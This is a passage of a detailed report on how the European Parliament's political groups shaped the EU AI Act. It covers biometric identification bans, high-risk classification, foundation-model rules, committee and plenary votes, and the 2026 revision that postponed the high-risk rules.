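Renew was less united on what counts as biometric identification. Tudorache signed two versions of an exemption for systems that check whether people are who they claim to be. Amendment 374 exempts them if that is their sole purpose, while 375 also requires prior consent. A gym that scanned its members' faces at the door without asking them would be exempt under 374 but probably not under 375. He may have signed both to keep the support of two parts of his group.

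Hahn, Renew's other negotiator, joined Tudorache in proposing amendment 348, which adds support for small firms and start-ups to the Act's aims. Sandro Gozi did too, according to Parltrack's *193 Amendments of Sandro GOZI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Renew wanted both strict limits on the police and lighter treatment of business, so it was a possible partner for the left on bans and for the EPP on costs.

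Liberals also proposed a new article to bring the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) within the scope of the Act, with a reference to blockchain-backed currencies. Bertuzzi's overview gave this proposal a paragraph and did not mention general-purpose AI. Members were already working on general-purpose AI, as Voss's Article 23a shows, but ChatGPT was still five months from release, and the subject was not yet one of the disputes covered in the news.

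### The Greens and the smaller groups

The Greens wanted the longest list of bans. Besides biometric identification, they asked to ban emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as sex or ethnic origin) and all automated monitoring of human behaviour. The argument for these bans is that software can harm people without identifying them. For example, a camera that flags a traveller as nervous can lead to a search, and a program that tracks how often a worker looks away from the screen can lead to a warning.

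However, a ban on "all" monitoring, if read literally, could cover a system that alerts a drowsy driver. Bertuzzi reported that the Greens' demands on bans went too far for most members.

They also wanted to add several uses to the high-risk list, including software that recommends media content and algorithms used in health insurance, payments and debt collection. Operators would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and systems would have to meet strict environmental requirements. A separate amendment dealt with dark patterns, designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

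Members on both left and right wanted stronger investigative powers at EU level, but they disagreed about who should hold them. The EPP wanted the planned board of national regulators to set its own agenda. The Greens wanted the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, to run the board's secretariat and supervise large companies directly. Those companies would then have faced one regulator with long experience of privacy law but little of product safety law, on which most of the Act was modelled.

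Bertuzzi reported that every group had submitted several hundred amendments, but he attributed no specific demand to The Left, the ECR or ID. He said the left of the chamber in general wanted a broad definition, and The Left presumably agreed. The ECR amendment that helped shape the October compromise on confidentiality suggests that the group had some sympathy with business, but it does not show what the group thought of facial recognition.

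### The debate of 30 June

The joint committee discussed the amendments in public on 30 June. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022* (2022), the Swedish version of the minutes, lists the speakers but not what they said. Benifei and Tudorache opened. Tom Vandenkendelaere and Voss followed for the EPP, Petar Vitanov for the Social Democrats, Hahn for Renew, Sergey Lagodinsky for the Greens and Cornelia Ernst for The Left. Voss and Lagodinsky then spoke again, for the legal affairs and culture committees. Irina Orssich replied for the Commission, and the co-rapporteurs closed the debate.

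Benifei told the meeting that "all these amendments show how important this regulation is," according to Agence Europe.

Nobody spoke for the ECR or ID, and none of the fifteen members on the attendance list belonged to either group. Both groups were larger than The Left, which did speak, and both had tabled amendments.

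## How the compromises settled the main disputes

Benifei and Tudorache spent the autumn of 2022 sending compromise amendments to the shadow rapporteurs in batches. They could deal with subjects such as confidentiality and fines fairly early. Other amendments had to wait because they depended on larger disputes over what counts as AI, when police may use biometric identification, which listed uses are high-risk, and what developers of general-purpose AI must do.

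The vote slipped repeatedly. The first planned date, 9 November 2022, passed with the talks unfinished. Around the end of March 2023 the committees planned to vote on 26 April and the full Parliament on 31 May, according to Mangin, in *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. The groups reached their deal on 27 April, a day after the committees were supposed to have voted on it. The committees finally voted on 11 May and adopted the report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament printed the roll call on the report's last page:

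| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two EPP members who voted against were Kokalari and Tobé, who had wanted to drop the ban on live biometric identification. The Left's two shadow rapporteurs, Ernst and Konečná, also voted against. Lacapelle, probably ID's negotiator, voted in favour, although the October compromises had taken nothing from his group's amendments. Voss did not vote.

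The full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and talks with the Council began that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. The S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left had only about 350 members between them, so the text also drew many votes from further right, probably mostly from the EPP. In March 2024 Parliament voted 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, to approve the version it had agreed with the Council.

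### The definition of AI

The definition of an AI system was the easiest of the four disputes to settle. Mangin reported that by the end of March 2023 the groups had agreed to align it with the OECD's definition, as several of them and a number of industry organisations had requested. GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers, quotes the resulting text, under which an AI system is "machine-based" and works with varying levels of autonomy. Its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and its outputs, such as predictions or decisions, affect its physical or virtual surroundings.

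The co-rapporteurs agreed to drop the Commission's list of techniques, which they had kept in their draft. The EPP got the OECD's wording but not the limit to machine learning that Voss had wanted.

The negotiators moved the dispute over older software into the recitals without resolving it. Recital 6 of the adopted amendments says the definition should rest on characteristics such as learning, reasoning or modelling, which distinguish AI from simpler software (European Parliament, 2024). Recital 6a says simpler techniques such as decision trees may also create legal gaps that the Act needs to address, particularly when combined with machine learning. A bank that scored borrowers with a decision tree could have cited recital 6 to argue that it was exempt, and its regulator could have cited recital 6a in response.

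Parliament's definition also dropped "content" from the list of outputs, which was odd given that ChatGPT had been released a few months earlier. Recital 6 makes up for the omission by treating content as a form of prediction.

The 2024 law put "content" back. It also requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and one of its recitals excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This gave the EPP part of what it wanted. But the same recital counts logic- and knowledge-based methods as AI if they involve inference, so the law is still not limited to machine learning.

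### Biometric identification

According to Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, the deal of 27 April allowed biometric identification only after the event, using recordings, in cases of serious crime and with a judge's prior approval. The S&D, Renew and the Greens had asked for a complete ban but conceded this exception to the EPP. In return, they expected the EPP to tolerate a ban with no exceptions on live identification.

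The EPP never fully accepted this. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* reported that, on the eve of the committee vote, the ban was still outside the compromise and due for a separate vote because the EPP opposed it. The EPP lost that vote. Agence Europe later wrote that the other groups had conceded the exception for recordings only after this defeat. That order is probably wrong, because Mangin had already described the exception in April.

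The campaign group EDRi credits members of all seven political groups with the biometric deal (*European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society*, 2023). This is compatible with The Left's votes against the report, since a member can support one part of a bill and still vote against the whole.

Members had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary vote, and the EPP used one to reopen the question of live identification. This surprised the other groups, who thought the EPP had already received its concession. Euronews (2023) reported that the amendment would have let police use live identification to search for missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack, and to find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. The group also proposed a recital stating that in extraordinary circumstances the risks could be "outweighed by the substantial benefits to society".

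Parliament rejected the amendment, voting down the recital by 327 votes to 233. The EPP had about 177 members, so at least 50 or so of the 233 votes in favour came from other groups.

Members also voted separately on parts of the committees' own text. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists votes on amendments 220 to 223, which removed the Commission's exceptions for live use, and on amendment 227, which contained the rule on recordings. Parliament kept both the live ban and the rule on recordings, according to ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights*. ECNL, which campaigns for civil society organisations, regretted that Parliament had rejected bans on harmful AI in migration.

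The Council had never accepted a complete ban, and in the negotiations that followed Parliament gave up most of what it had won:

| Practice | Parliament's text, June 2023 | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Banned for everyone | Banned for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Allowed as a high-risk use |
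| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build databases | Banned | Banned |

The three exceptions for live use are close to the ones that the EPP supported and Parliament voted down in June 2023, six months before the compromise. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and their country must first pass a law allowing the practice.

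The law is looser on recordings than the compromise the EPP had accepted. Police investigating any crime may use the technology to look for a suspect. They must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, though not necessarily from a court. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect if it is based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Police could therefore run a shop's footage of a thief through a face-matching system without authorisation. Parliament's text would have prohibited this even with a judge's approval, because shoplifting was not on the list of serious crimes.

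### When a listed use is high-risk

Parliament agreed with the EPP that Annex III alone would classify too many systems as high-risk. Under the April deal, a system used for one of the listed purposes would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant" risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The negotiators chose criteria for judging that risk, such as the severity, duration and likelihood of the possible harm. They dropped Voss's narrower condition that the system itself must make the final decision.

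Voss had also wanted providers to judge the risk for themselves, and the groups compromised. A provider could claim an exemption for a system it thought harmless, such as software to rank job applicants, but it would have to send its reasons to the national authority, which had three months to object. If the provider sold the system before the three months were up and its judgment turned out to be wrong, it could be fined.

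NGOs still objected to the arrangement, warning in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* that the test could turn the Act into self-regulation. This was a real risk because an understaffed authority might let three months pass without reading the notice. But a regulator that knows which companies have claimed an exemption can at least return to them later.

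The left got a longer list of high-risk systems in exchange for accepting the filter. Parliament's summary of the committee text mentions the addition of systems for influencing voters and the recommendation systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users.

On 29 March the groups also agreed on a new duty for users of high-risk systems, who would first have to carry out an impact assessment that considers fundamental rights. Parliament's final text exempted critical infrastructure but otherwise covered both private companies and public bodies. Users that could not find a way to mitigate the harms they had identified would have to refrain from using the system.

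The 2024 law kept both the filter and the assessment but weakened the controls on them. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a person to assess or improves work that a person has finished. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and registers the system in the EU database, but does not have to wait for an authority to respond.

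However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the law. Software that ranks job applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics therefore cannot use the exemption, even if a person makes the final choice.

The impact assessment shrank more and now applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that buys recruitment software does not have to carry out an assessment. The law kept systems for influencing voters on the high-risk list but dropped social media recommendation systems.

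### General-purpose AI

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the co-rapporteurs' draft had separate rules for general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position on the Act six days later. Parliament was still negotiating its position, so it could respond to ChatGPT first.

By April 2023 some members wanted a separate law on the subject, as Mangin reported, but the political groups chose to add the rules to the AI Act. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and put duties on the companies that make such models.

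The 2023 text gave the developer of a foundation model duties regardless of how its customers used the model. This reversed the approach of 2022, when Tudorache had wanted the duties to fall on whoever gave a system its purpose. Even Voss had asked for duties on the original developer only where a high-risk use was possible.

GALA describes the rules as tiered. Developers of all foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register the model in the EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-made, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish information about the copyrighted material in its training data. Agence Europe reported fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Tudorache told the news service that negotiators had looked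 at penalties in the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets to keep the fines consistent with them.

The text also created an AI Office to monitor foundation models and talk regularly with their developers. It was to be an independent EU body in Brussels, accountable to Parliament and the Council.

The 2024 law has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", the term that replaced "foundation models". It requires most developers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Parliament would have required small developers to assess and reduce risks too. Maximum fines rose to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and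 the AI Office became part of the Commission instead of an independent body.

Parliament's late changes on large models survived better than its stricter position on biometrics. Member states' governments had a strong interest in police powers and had defended them since 2021, but hardly anyone had a settled policy on large models when ChatGPT appeared.

### The 2026 revision

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules and simplifying parts of the Act.

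IMCO and LIBE again led jointly on the AI part of the proposal, and many of the negotiators were familiar, according to Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Benifei, Hahn and Van Sparrentak were shadow rapporteurs in IMCO, and Voss was one in LIBE. The co-rapporteurs were Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, and Arba Kokalari, who had voted against the Act in committee three years earlier. Their draft report, like the 2022 one, contained only what the two could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*.

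The committees worked much faster this time. They adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament reached a deal with the Council on 7 May and gave its final approval on 16 June.

Support was weaker in the final vote, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Renew and the groups on the far right thought the simplification too modest, and that the ECR abstained for that reason. The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

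The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (8 July 2026) leaves the definition of AI and the existing biometric bans unchanged. It adds two bans to the article that contains the biometric ones, on AI that produces intimate images of real people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

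The postponement does affect biometrics, though. The rule that police need authorisation to identify people from recordings moved to December 2027 with the other duties of users of high-risk systems. A police force that has such a system by then has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design.

The filter for high-risk uses stays. According to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the committees restored a simplified duty to register exempted systems. The final law kept this duty, but providers no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider a system harmless. They must still record their reasons and give them to authorities on request, so the change has little effect on regulators, but journalists and NGOs lose the easiest way to check a company's claim. Users who must assess the effect on fundamental rights may now reuse parts of their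 data protection assessment.

The main change for general-purpose AI is that the AI Office alone now enforces the rules for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. In 2022, Benifei and Tudorache proposed giving the Commission similar powers for serious breaches of any kind.

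In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. This is fair for the high-risk rules, because most of their substance is intact, but it understates the importance of the new bans and the AI Office's powers.

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to decide itself when the rules would start to apply, once the standards were ready, but the co-rapporteurs insisted on fixed dates, as PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reported. For some products the delay will last longer. For example, a company that lawfully puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements,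 as long as it does not significantly change the design.

Both dates still stand and are listed in the 21 October 2026 update of Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*. By then the standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards, on quality management. The Commission cannot extend the deadline on its own, so if the other standards are late again, Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law to extend it.
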